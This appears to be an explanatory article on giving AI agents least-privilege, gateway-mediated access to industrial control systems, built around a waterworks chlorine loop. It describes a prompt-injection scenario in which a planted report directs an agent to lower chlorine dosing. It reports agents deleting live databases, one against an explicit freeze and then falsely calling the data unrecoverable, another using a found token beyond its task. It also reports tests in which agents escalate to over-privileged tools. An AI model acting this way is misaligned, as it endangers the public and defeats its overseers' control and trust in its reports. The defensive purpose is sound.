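# AI agents and industrial control systems: least-privilege credentials and mediated access

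## Industrial control systems, AI agents and credentials

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. It includes the industrial control systems that run factories, power stations and waterworks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks. Plant owners are now adding AI to their systems, and one option is an AI agent, software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. An agent that can reach a controller can cause physical effects, so the risk depends largely on which passwords, keys or open connections the agent holds, and for how long.

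### One control loop in a small waterworks

A small waterworks might draw 50 cubic metres of river water an hour. It filters the water, adds chlorine solution with a dosing pump, and holds the water for 30 minutes in a contact tank while the chlorine kills bacteria. An analyser at the tank outlet measures the residual, the chlorine still in the water. The water then flows to a town.

*Principles and Practices of Drinking-water Chlorination* (2017), a World Health Organization guide for small and medium supplies, specifies at least 30 minutes of contact with a chlorine residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), at a pH below 8. At least 0.2 mg/L should remain when the water reaches the customer, and the level should never exceed 5 mg/L. Chlorine decays along the pipes, so treatment plants aim for more than the minimum at the outlet. In the guide's example, water leaves the plant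 at 1.0 mg/L, but no chlorine remains in two of the network's four branches, one with dirty pipes and one with stagnant water.

The example works also aims for 1.0 mg/L. That target is the setpoint, the value a controller tries to hold. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that directly runs valves, motors and pumps, and it sits in a cabinet near the dosing pump. The loop runs as follows:

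1. The analyser measures the residual and sends it to the PLC, typically as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. On an instrument with a range of 0 to 5 mg/L, a residual of 1.0 arrives as 7.2 milliamps.
2. The PLC subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error.
3. From the error the PLC calculates a new pump speed and sends it to the pump.
4. The pump adds more or less chlorine, the residual shifts, and the analyser registers the shift on a later cycle.

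The PLC also reads a flow meter and scales the dose to the flow. NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's drinking-water guidelines, describes this combination as ideal. Suppose the river water consumes 0.5 mg/L of chlorine. The pump must then add 1.5 mg/L, or 75 grams an hour, to leave a residual of 1.0 mg/L. When heavy rain washes organic matter into the river, consumption rises to 0.8 mg/L and the analyser reads 0.7. The PLC gradually raises the dose to 1.8 mg/L, or 90 grams an hour, and brings the residual back to 1.0 without anyone at the works intervening.

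The usual formula for the third step has three terms, $u = K_P e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D \frac{de}{dt}$, where $e$ is the error and $u$ the controller's output. Engineers tune the three gains $K$ to the speed of the process. At the example works, a correction takes half an hour to reach the analyser, so the gains have to be low. Taumata Arowai's *Monitoring, water treatment and drinking-water*, guidance from New Zealand's water regulator, describes how gains that are too high make the process swing back and forth past the setpoint. In bad cases, the swings grow until tanks overflow or equipment fails.

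An operator monitors and controls all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which shows the residual, the pump status and any alarms. Taumata Arowai explains that the control logic usually sits in the PLC, which SCADA communicates with. At some works the operator can also connect from a laptop at home to switch equipment on or off and change setpoints, which often saves a night-time drive.

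The loop will hold any setpoint that the PLC's program accepts. If someone enters 0.1 instead of 1.0, the PLC slows the pump and keeps the chlorine residual at 0.1. NHMRC warn that even short periods of poor chlorination can seriously endanger public health, and recommend alarms that are monitored 24 hours a day. But alarm thresholds, like the setpoint and the loop's gains, are settings that can be changed.

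The chlorine reading can also look normal while disinfection fails, because disinfection depends roughly on the residual multiplied by the contact time. WHO's minimums of 0.5 mg/L and 30 minutes give a product of 15, while the example plant normally runs at 1.0 mg/L for 30 minutes, which gives 30. If someone doubles the flow through the tank, the contact time halves and the product drops to 15. The plant then has no margin above the product of WHO's minimums, but the screen still reads 1.0 mg/L.

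### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort the equipment in and around a plant with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from level 0 at the machinery to level 5 in the corporate offices. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in plants. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), maps established and potential uses of AI onto the model, treating levels 4 and 5 as one. The table adds the example waterworks to this mapping.

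| Level | What sits there | At the example waterworks | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, flow meter, dosing pump | A source of data for training predictive models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
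| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operator screens | The SCADA computer, and the workstation from which engineers program the PLC | Predictive models that look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | E-mail, work orders, purchasing | AI agents and large language models for business processes; analysis of plant data; threat detection |

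Most of the agents relevant here run on a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The guidance places LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and narrower predictive models at levels 0 to 3. An agent at level 4 or 5 is several levels above the dosing pump and can't affect the chlorine until someone builds a path down to the pump. This may change, because CISA and ASD's ACSC also expect vendors to sell devices with built-in AI for engineering work and for modifying control.

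### How a plant differs from an office

Errors in industrial control can have physical effects that restoring a backup can't reverse, such as a town drinking under-chlorinated water. At more hazardous sites, such as refineries and nuclear plants, owners typically add a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses set limits.

Plant equipment also stays in service far longer than office computers, which last three to five years. NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and notes that a whole system can run for more than 20, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing security patches. Even when patches exist, installing them is slow. Restarting a server is routine in an office, but restarting the wrong machine at the waterworks can stop the chlorine. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks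 ahead, and both the vendor and the plant owner need to test an update before it is installed. Some older devices have no password protection or encryption, and no spare memory to add them.

Office and OT security also have different priorities. Office security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system works when someone needs it). For OT, NIST put safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. The same guide's executive summary places integrity ahead of availability, but both lists put confidentiality last. This ordering rules out some ordinary security practices. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office but could be dangerous when an operator is trying to stop a chemical overdose. NIST therefore want strict control of access to OT that still leaves operators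 free to work the equipment, and they treat any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An LLM produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it accepts. At the waterworks, the list might include `read_residual` and `set_chlorine_setpoint`. If an operator asks the agent to prepare for a storm, the model might call the first tool, receive the current reading, and then produce the text `set_chlorine_setpoint(1.2)`. An ordinary program surrounding the model parses that text as a request, connects to the SCADA server and makes the change. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces either another request or a final answer.

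The program surrounding the model makes the connection, so that program has to log in, and the model never needs access to a password. The designer decides where the program runs and who controls it.

Agents behave less predictably than PLCs. A PLC program with the same inputs and stored values normally gives the same output. Developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same request can lead to different tool calls. LLMs also hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements, such as an invented chlorine reading that looks much like a real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

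Unlike those failures, prompt injection requires an attacker, who places text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose the waterworks agent summarises contractors' reports each morning. An outsider who can add a document to those reports could write in it that the analyser is faulty and that the setpoint must be changed to 0.1 until further notice. The model may ignore the line, or it may produce the corresponding tool call. If it produces the call, the outsider has changed the town's water without stealing a password or touching the plant network, because the agent already had the access.

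### What counts as a credential

A credential is anything that lets its holder act on a system. The common forms are:

- a password;
- a cryptographic key, a long secret number with which a program can prove its identity without sending the secret itself;
- a certificate, a file in which a trusted issuer vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular person or machine;
- a token, a string of characters that a login service issues and that other systems then accept in place of a password;
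- an open session, a connection to which someone has already logged in.

Open sessions are easy to overlook. An operator may log in to SCADA in the morning and leave the window open all day. An agent that can control the mouse on that computer can change a setpoint under the operator's name, even though a search of its files would find no passwords. An agent could also use a remote-access connection that a contractor forgot to close.

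How long a credential lasts matters as much as its form. A standing credential, such as a password kept in an agent's settings file for months, stays valid between tasks. A short-lived credential covers one task and expires within minutes. Under the rule of least privilege, a program or person gets only the access its task requires. Both kinds of credential can limit the scope of access this way, but only a short-lived one also limits its duration. NIST already recommends restricting OT users to the privileges their role requires and keeping their plant accounts separate from their office accounts.

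### Reading, recommending and write-back

The access an agent needs depends on what its owner wants it to do. Reading data requires the least. An agent on the office network could study a daily copy of the historian's data and report that the dosing pump is wearing out, without any connection to the pump. Reading still carries some risk, because network diagrams and control logic are valuable to anyone planning an attack.

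An agent can also recommend a change, such as raising the setpoint to 1.2 mg/L before a storm, and leave an operator to decide and enter the number. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest feeding such recommendations into the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The protection depends on the operator's attention, because an operator who accepts every suggestion without checking it has in effect given the agent control. The same agencies warn that staff can come to rely too heavily on AI and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

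Write-back is the ability of an AI system to send values or commands into the control system. It includes changing a setpoint, stopping a pump, adjusting a gain or alarm threshold, and loading new program code onto the PLC. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with write-back because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Official advice in this area is still at an early stage. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened a revision of the 2023 handbook in January, proposes new or expanded guidance on AI in OT as one item in a long list of technologies.

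Under least privilege, an agent whose work includes write-back should hold no standing credentials for the control equipment. It should act only by sending requests to a separate authority, the gateway, which checks each request and issues any command itself.

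## Why an AI agent should hold no standing credentials

The case for a gateway starts from two rules that computer scientists had written down by the mid-1970s, when their main concern was many people sharing one large computer. One is least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and if a privilege is misused, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it. Under this rule, a waterworks agent that studies past readings and recommends setpoints gets no login for the PLC, because it doesn't need one.

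The other rule, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on reliably identifying who made each request. Saved results of earlier checks are suspect under this rule because permissions may since have changed.

If an agent logs in to SCADA at 7 a.m. and stays connected, the server checks the password once and then accepts commands all day. Suppose a technician takes the chlorine analyser out of service at noon, and the supervisor decides that nobody should change the setpoint until the analyser is back. At 12:05 the agent can still change the setpoint because its session is still open. If the agent had to send each request to a gateway, the supervisor could withdraw the permission there and the next request would fail.

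Security designers try to keep the code that checks access small enough to inspect line by line, because a flaw that grants too much access rarely shows up in normal use. Nobody can inspect an LLM that way, but an ordinary program that compares a requested setpoint with two limits takes only a few lines. This is a good reason to put the check outside the model.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a fault from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

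One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the request came from the compiler, so the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and being unable to specify which one it was using for which file. Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and authorise the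 holder to use it. The customer would hand one over with the request, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

An agent with its own SCADA login is in the same position as the compiler. If a report from a contractor who has no authority to change a setpoint leads the agent to request 0.1 mg/L, the SCADA server checks only the agent's login, which is valid.

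A gateway can reach equipment throughout the plant. If it uses that access for whatever the agent requests, the contractor can still reach the dosing pump through the gateway. The gateway therefore has to check each request against the authority of the person or task behind it.

### The May 2026 joint guidance

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK applied this reasoning to agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released through ASD's ACSC on 1 May 2026. The guidance deals mainly with LLM agents in IT environments but is also for operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies discuss privilege risks first because, they say, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

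Designers often grant those privileges too broadly. The agencies cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess access also spreads between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who takes over B can also affect A.

The agencies' longest privilege example is an invented organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alarm, and the audit logs show a trusted agent that appears to be doing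 its job. The agencies identify this as a confused deputy.

A gateway could have stopped part of this attack by refusing a contract change that nobody in purchasing had requested. But the other agents would still have trusted the compromised one, and a false payment that met every rule would have gone through.

In another example, a customer-support agent receives its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The attacker can then use account functions that, under complete mediation, would have required a fresh check each time, and goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

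The agencies recommend checking every request at a central point, barring agents from changing their own privileges, and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. They do not recommend keeping equipment credentials away from agents altogether. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and their advice on short-lived credentials for high-impact actions allows the agent to hold those too. A gateway that issues the command itself is stricter, because the agent doesn't need equipment credentials.

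ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider whether a repetitive task could be dropped. Taken literally, this advice rules out using an agent for chlorine dosing, with or without a gateway. But they also call for human approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action, so they evidently expect some agents to propose such actions. The safest reading for a plant owner is that a gateway doesn't make a high-risk task low-risk.

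### Why agents need tighter limits than ordinary software

Plants already run ordinary programs that log in with permanent passwords, such as the one that copies readings into a historian database. Giving an agent the same password is riskier, partly because the agent reads text from outsiders.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that text is so hard to make safe. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. LLMs offer no such separation. David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, unlike the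 compiler's fault, which had a fix.

He therefore advises designers to use ordinary, predictable software to constrain what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an LLM processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A contractor can't change the chlorine setpoint, so an agent reading the contractor's report shouldn't be able to either. A standing credential conflicts with this rule because it gives the agent the same access whatever it is reading.

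Agents also vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three forms of consistency: whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way on repeated attempts, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money. When the steps vary, the agent is harder to audit and can fail in different ways.

An owner's trial of an agent can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a harmful tool call in one run out of 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it completes 100 test runs without a harmful call is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. If a waterworks then runs it every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, it will make a harmful call about once a week on average.

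Agents also act quickly, and ASD's ACSC warns that they can outpace the people monitoring them. A PLC is fast too, but it repeats a known calculation. If an agent at the waterworks lowers the setpoint, the PLC starts to cut the dose at once, but the affected water takes half an hour to reach the analyser. At 50 cubic metres an hour, the contact tank by then holds 25 cubic metres of it. An operator watching the chlorine reading for that half hour would have seen nothing wrong.

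### Prompt injection

A gateway limits what an attacker can do through it after a successful prompt injection, but it doesn't make the injection less likely to succeed. If the contractor's report contains a false instruction to lower the setpoint to 0.1 mg/L, the model may still produce the tool call. If the gateway accepts only values from 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L, it refuses that call. If it offers no request for changing alarm thresholds or PLC code, the attacker can't use the agent to change those through the gateway.

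Refused tool calls can also warn of an attack. David C expects that attackers will usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed calls may expose it early. If the agent holds a standing SCADA login, the first attempt might work.

### Honest error

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. It may misplace a decimal point and request 12 mg/L instead of 1.2, or confuse two pumps with similar names. The gateway can catch the 12 mg/L request because it is outside the permitted range, but it can catch the wrong pump only if the agent's task doesn't include that pump.

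In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it to the agent many times, including eleven times in capital letters. But Replit then used a single database for previews, testing and live data, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported, so an agent doing development work could reach the live records.

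The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin restored it anyway, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

Several accounts repeat the agent's explanation that it panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible story about its own conduct as easily as a false claim about backups. The access arrangements are better established. The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr complained that Replit's design offered no way to enforce it. Replit's main remedy was to remove the agent's default access to live data, which works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

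### Action beyond the assigned task

An agent may also use access that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent from Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The database ran on Railway, a cloud service. According to Railway's account, given by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway access token stored on the user's computer and used it to delete the data.

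Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said he had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reported that the deletion took nine seconds and that the latest available backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

Abdelwahab concedes that the token carried the broadest access Railway offers and that the company's set-up process had not made the narrower options obvious. But a narrower token might not have saved the database either. He describes Railway's tokens as differing in which projects they can reach, and doesn't say that any of them excludes deletion. Least privilege has to limit what a credential can do as well as where it works.

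The PocketOS agent did not need its own credential because it found one. An owner who wants an agent to hold no standing credentials must therefore also remove them from every file and machine the agent can read. With no token on the computer, the agent would have had to request the deletion, and a gateway could have refused the request or passed it to a person.

Both incidents happened in office software, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies involved, which had reputations to protect. They are good evidence that agents will use excessive access, but they don't show how often. Both companies recovered their data, but a waterworks can't recover water that people have already drunk.

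Agents have also exceeded the scope of their tasks in tests. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) covers eleven models that could choose between higher-privilege and lower-privilege tools. Most used the higher-privilege tools at a noticeable rate even though the lower-privilege ones were enough. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. The behavior became more common after a tool failed, when many agents moved quickly to higher-privilege tools instead of trying other lower-privilege ones.

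An agent can choose a broader tool than its task needs even when no attacker is involved. *FORTIS* (2026) finds that under ordinary conditions, models favour tools that require fewer inputs. They also tend to pick one tool that covers many resources instead of using a narrow tool several times. An agent asked to adjust three alarm thresholds might similarly choose a tool that rewrites every threshold in the plant.

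*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labels showing each tool's privilege reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model with a measurable problem, and that adding an instruction to follow least privilege reduced it further. But an agent may ignore the labels after a failure, when it is most likely to escalate. If the gateway offers only a narrow request for changing the setpoint, the agent has nothing more powerful to try after a failure, unless it finds a route around the gateway.

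### Theft of the credential

Someone who steals an agent's password can issue commands in the agent's name, and the model's training and instructions do not restrain the thief. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. Monitoring may miss the thief's commands because they appear to come from a familiar user. A thief could use a SCADA password stored in an agent's settings file for months.

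Separation keeps equipment passwords off the agent's computer. The agent still needs a credential to prove its identity to the gateway, and a thief could steal it. But the thief could use it only to send requests that the gateway checks, and only briefly if the credential is short-lived. Separation also concentrates the equipment credentials behind the gateway, which makes the gateway a more valuable target than any single agent.

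### Harmful requests that the gateway permits

Separation does not stop a harmful request that lies within the permitted range. Suppose an attacker persuades the waterworks agent to request a chlorine setpoint of 0.8 mg/L instead of the usual 1.0. The gateway accepts the request because it permits setpoints from 0.8 to 1.5. The water still meets WHO's minimum for disinfection at the works, but if the pipes to one district consume 0.7 mg/L, customers there receive water with 0.1 mg/L instead of 0.3, which is below WHO's recommended minimum of 0.2. The owner could narrow the range, but the agent would then be less useful when the river changes.

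The timing of requests also matters. An agent could alternate between requesting 0.8 and 1.5 every few minutes, and a gateway that judged each value on its own would accept every request, even though the chlorine level would never settle. An agent might also fail to request an increase before a storm, and a gateway can't prevent that by refusing requests.

The joint guidance gives an office example of the problem. An organisation lets an agent that installs software updates write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it complies and deletes evidence that investigators might need. If the organisation moved the same permissions to a gateway, the agent could still delete the logs. A gateway helps only if it allows less than the agent's own permissions did, or if it checks who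 is asking. The insider was not in the privileged IT group, so checking the requester would have prevented the deletion.

Any set of rules that lets the agent do useful work leaves some risk. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

### The comparison with human operators

One objection is that human operators already hold standing credentials for plant equipment, even though they mistype setpoints, fall for fraudulent e-mails and leave sessions open overnight. If a waterworks lets a tired operator control chlorine dosing, it may seem arbitrary to deny the same login to an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

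Abdelwahab answers that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse. He offers no measurements, and he works for the company whose service carried out the PocketOS deletion. The tests in which agents turned to more powerful tools after a failure give his second point some support. But many people also make a mistake worse while trying to fix it, and future agents may improve.

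In the PocketOS case, Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface. Much of what protects a plant from its operators may similarly be built into the operator's screen, such as a confirmation box or a limit on what a person can type, so an agent that uses the same password through a different connection can bypass it.

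Operators also need direct access in a way that agents don't. If a pump starts to overdose chlorine, someone must be able to stop it at once, even if the gateway has failed, so taking away an operator's login could endanger people. Taking away an agent's login is mostly an inconvenience, because the PLC continues to control the dose and the operator can still change the setpoint if the agent can't act.

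Many of these controls should apply to people as well as agents. A limit in the PLC that rejects a setpoint of 0.1 protects the town from a mistyped value as well as from a manipulated model, and an operator's account should also carry no more access than the job requires. The argument for denying agents standing credentials would hold even if an agent made fewer mistakes than any operator, because it would still read text written by strangers and a thief could still copy its password.

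## Network separation between the agent and the plant

A stolen SCADA password is useful only to someone who can reach the SCADA server, and network separation limits who can. Plant owners usually build this separation around a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network that all traffic between office systems and the plant must pass through. Firewalls on either side of the DMZ block every connection that the owner has not allowed.

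### Where the agent sits

The agent at the example waterworks reads contractors' reports, work orders and weather forecasts, so it needs the office network and probably the internet. This is the main reason to keep it out of the plant network. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, including ASD's ACSC, published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers all kinds of plant connections. Under its "browse down" rule, an administrator's computer should be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages. An agent that reads text from strangers is less trustworthy than the SCADA server, so it shouldn't administer that server. The NCSC also wants monitoring, analytics and business systems to have no direct control over plant equipment.

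The agent belongs on the office side, at level 4 of the Purdue model. The gateway belongs in the DMZ, on a different machine from the agent. If they shared a machine, an agent that could run code there might find the gateway's passwords.

### How readings reach the agent

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system never has persistent access to the plant network. They suggest exporting only the features or summaries the AI needs, through one-way transfers and intermediate stores that the plant's owner audits. If the agent instead logged in to the plant's historian, the firewall would need an opening for traffic into the plant, and an attacker who took over the agent could use the same opening.

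The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement with a second historian in the DMZ. At the waterworks it could run as follows:

1. The historian in the plant records the chlorine residual, the flow and the pump speed.
2. Once a minute, a program in the plant opens a connection outward and sends the new readings to the second historian.
3. Software in the DMZ checks that each record has the expected form, such as a time, a sensor name and a number between 0 and 5, and stores it.
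4. The agent logs in to the second historian with a read-only credential and requests the past week's residuals.
5. The second historian answers from its own copy, and no part of the request enters the plant.

The industrial protocols that SCADA servers and PLCs use, such as Modbus, stay inside the plant.

The agent's readings are up to a minute old under this arrangement. That hardly matters at a works where a correction takes half an hour to reach the analyser, though it could matter in a faster process. A transfer that stops without anyone noticing is more dangerous. The agent could then mistake a 3 a.m. reading for the state of the water at noon, so its software should check the time on every reading.

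The copy also needs protection from tampering. An attacker who controls the second historian can't reach the dosing pump but can change a recorded chlorine residual from 1.0 mg/L to 0.5 mg/L. The agent may then recommend a higher setpoint for water that already has enough chlorine. An operator who checks the recommendation against the SCADA screen would see the discrepancy, and a gateway should make the same check against a reading taken inside the plant.

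### Data diodes

A connection opened from inside the plant still carries traffic in both directions. When the plant sends a batch of readings, the receiving computer normally sends back an acknowledgment, which enters the plant's network. An attacker in the DMZ could craft a reply that exploits a flaw in the sending program. Someone could also misconfigure the firewall and open a route inward.

A data diode physically removes the return route. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light transmitter on the plant side to a light sensor on the DMZ side. The DMZ side has no transmitter and the plant side has no sensor, so nothing in the DMZ can send a signal back along the fibre. The NCSC notes that a configuration mistake can't restore two-way traffic. A cheaper approximation combines firewall rules with UDP, a protocol that sends data without waiting for a reply, but an attacker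 or a careless engineer can change the rules.

Most office software relies on TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives and the sender resends whatever was lost. A diode has no return path for acknowledgments, so the sender can't determine whether a reading arrived. The sender can number the readings so that the receiver can detect a gap, but the receiver can't request the missing reading.

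Designers can compensate by sending everything more than once. Suppose the waterworks sends one record a minute, or 1,440 a day, and the link loses one in 1,000 at random. The link then loses about 1.4 records a day. If the waterworks sends each record twice, the chance of losing both copies is one in a million, or about one lost record every two years. Duplicates help less with real faults, because a receiver that loses power for an hour misses both copies of everything sent in that time.

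The diode also blocks useful traffic into the plant. The agent can't request readings every ten seconds instead of every minute, and a vendor can't log in through the diode to fix a fault. Security updates need another way in, often a laptop or portable drive, which can carry malicious software into the plant. The agent can't send a setpoint either, so a diode suits an agent that only reads or recommends, with an operator entering any change in SCADA.

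During an attack, an owner who has to cut the plant off from other networks may be able to leave the diode's one-way link running, so that engineers elsewhere can still watch the chlorine level.

The NCSC warns that a diode controls the direction of data but not its content. Some designers install a second diode pointing into the plant, with software on the plant side to process whatever arrives. The NCSC calls this an anti-pattern, a common design that engineers should avoid, because the second diode lets malicious messages through along with legitimate ones, and the software behind it still has to process them. For risky two-way traffic, the NCSC points to cross-domain solutions, which combine several controls. At a minimum, it expects hardware in these systems to verify the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side handles it.

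### The path for write-back

An agent that changes setpoints needs some path into the plant. The owner should build it separately from the read path, so that closing it doesn't cut off the agent's readings. It should also carry far less. At the waterworks, a change could travel like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway in the DMZ a request to raise the chlorine setpoint to 1.2 mg/L.
2. The gateway checks the request and, where the owner's rules require it, waits for an operator's approval.
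3. A small part of the gateway that runs inside the plant opens a connection outward to the DMZ and collects the approved change.
4. It sends the command to the SCADA server, which writes the new setpoint to the PLC.
5. The agent sees the new setpoint in the next batch of readings.

The third step follows the NCSC's rule that connections should start from inside the plant, so the owner does not have to open a port to outside traffic. The gateway's checks still have to catch bad commands, because the direction of the connection does not stop them.

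The firewall should permit this one connection and block everything else. Some firewalls can inspect the commands in traffic and distinguish reads from writes. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an attacker who takes over the firewall could read or alter the commands. The NCSC also recommends enabling connections only when someone needs them. An owner who uses the agent only to prepare for storms could keep the write path closed on dry days.

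CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that any new connection for AI be approved and go through the plant's existing DMZ or jump hosts. A jump host is a monitored computer that remote users must go through to reach plant equipment. Using these routes avoids creating a second, less protected entrance, but it does not by itself keep credentials away from the agent. An agent that logs in to a jump host and opens SCADA from there has an open session on the plant. The jump host can record the session and end it, but an ordinary jump host has no rule that would block a setpoint of 0.1 mg/L.

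Brokered connections have the same weakness. The NCSC describes a broker as an intermediary that accepts an outside connection and relays it to the equipment. If the broker relays everything the agent sends, the agent controls the equipment indirectly, so the agent's connection should end at the gateway.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give two reasons for limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop: safety, and delays that may make AI too slow for some control tasks. They don't prohibit such control. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest adding points for human intervention, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state.

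### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial automation security, provides a way to plan these paths using zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. Zones do not have to match Purdue levels. For example, two PLCs at level 1 can belong to different zones if one controls chlorine dosing and the other controls the car-park lights.

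The example waterworks could have an office zone for the agent, a DMZ for the gateway and the second historian, and a plant zone for SCADA and the original historian. The dosing PLC could have its own zone.

| From | To | What the conduit carries | Which side opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant historian | Second historian in the DMZ | Readings, outward only | Plant |
| Agent | Second historian in the DMZ | Read-only queries and their answers | Office |
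| Agent | Gateway in the DMZ | Setpoint requests and replies | Office |
| Gateway in the DMZ | Gateway's component in the plant | Approved setpoints | Plant |
| SCADA server | Dosing PLC | Setpoints, readings and alarms | Plant |

The plan has no conduit from the office to the SCADA server or the PLC. Even if the agent found the PLC's password in an old e-mail, it would have no permitted route to the PLC.

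Divisions within the plant's network matter too. The NCSC describes a flat network, one without internal barriers, where a contractor who connects to service one machine can reach all the others. If the waterworks had such a network, an attacker who took over the gateway's component in the plant could try to attack every PLC. Finer divisions can restrict each device to the few others it needs to contact, so that a sensor, for example, can reach only its own controller.

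A small waterworks may struggle to afford all this. The NCSC accepts that owners may have to do the work in stages, and presents its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the December guidance on AI is also voluntary and leaves existing legal obligations unchanged.

### The remote-access rule for the North American grid

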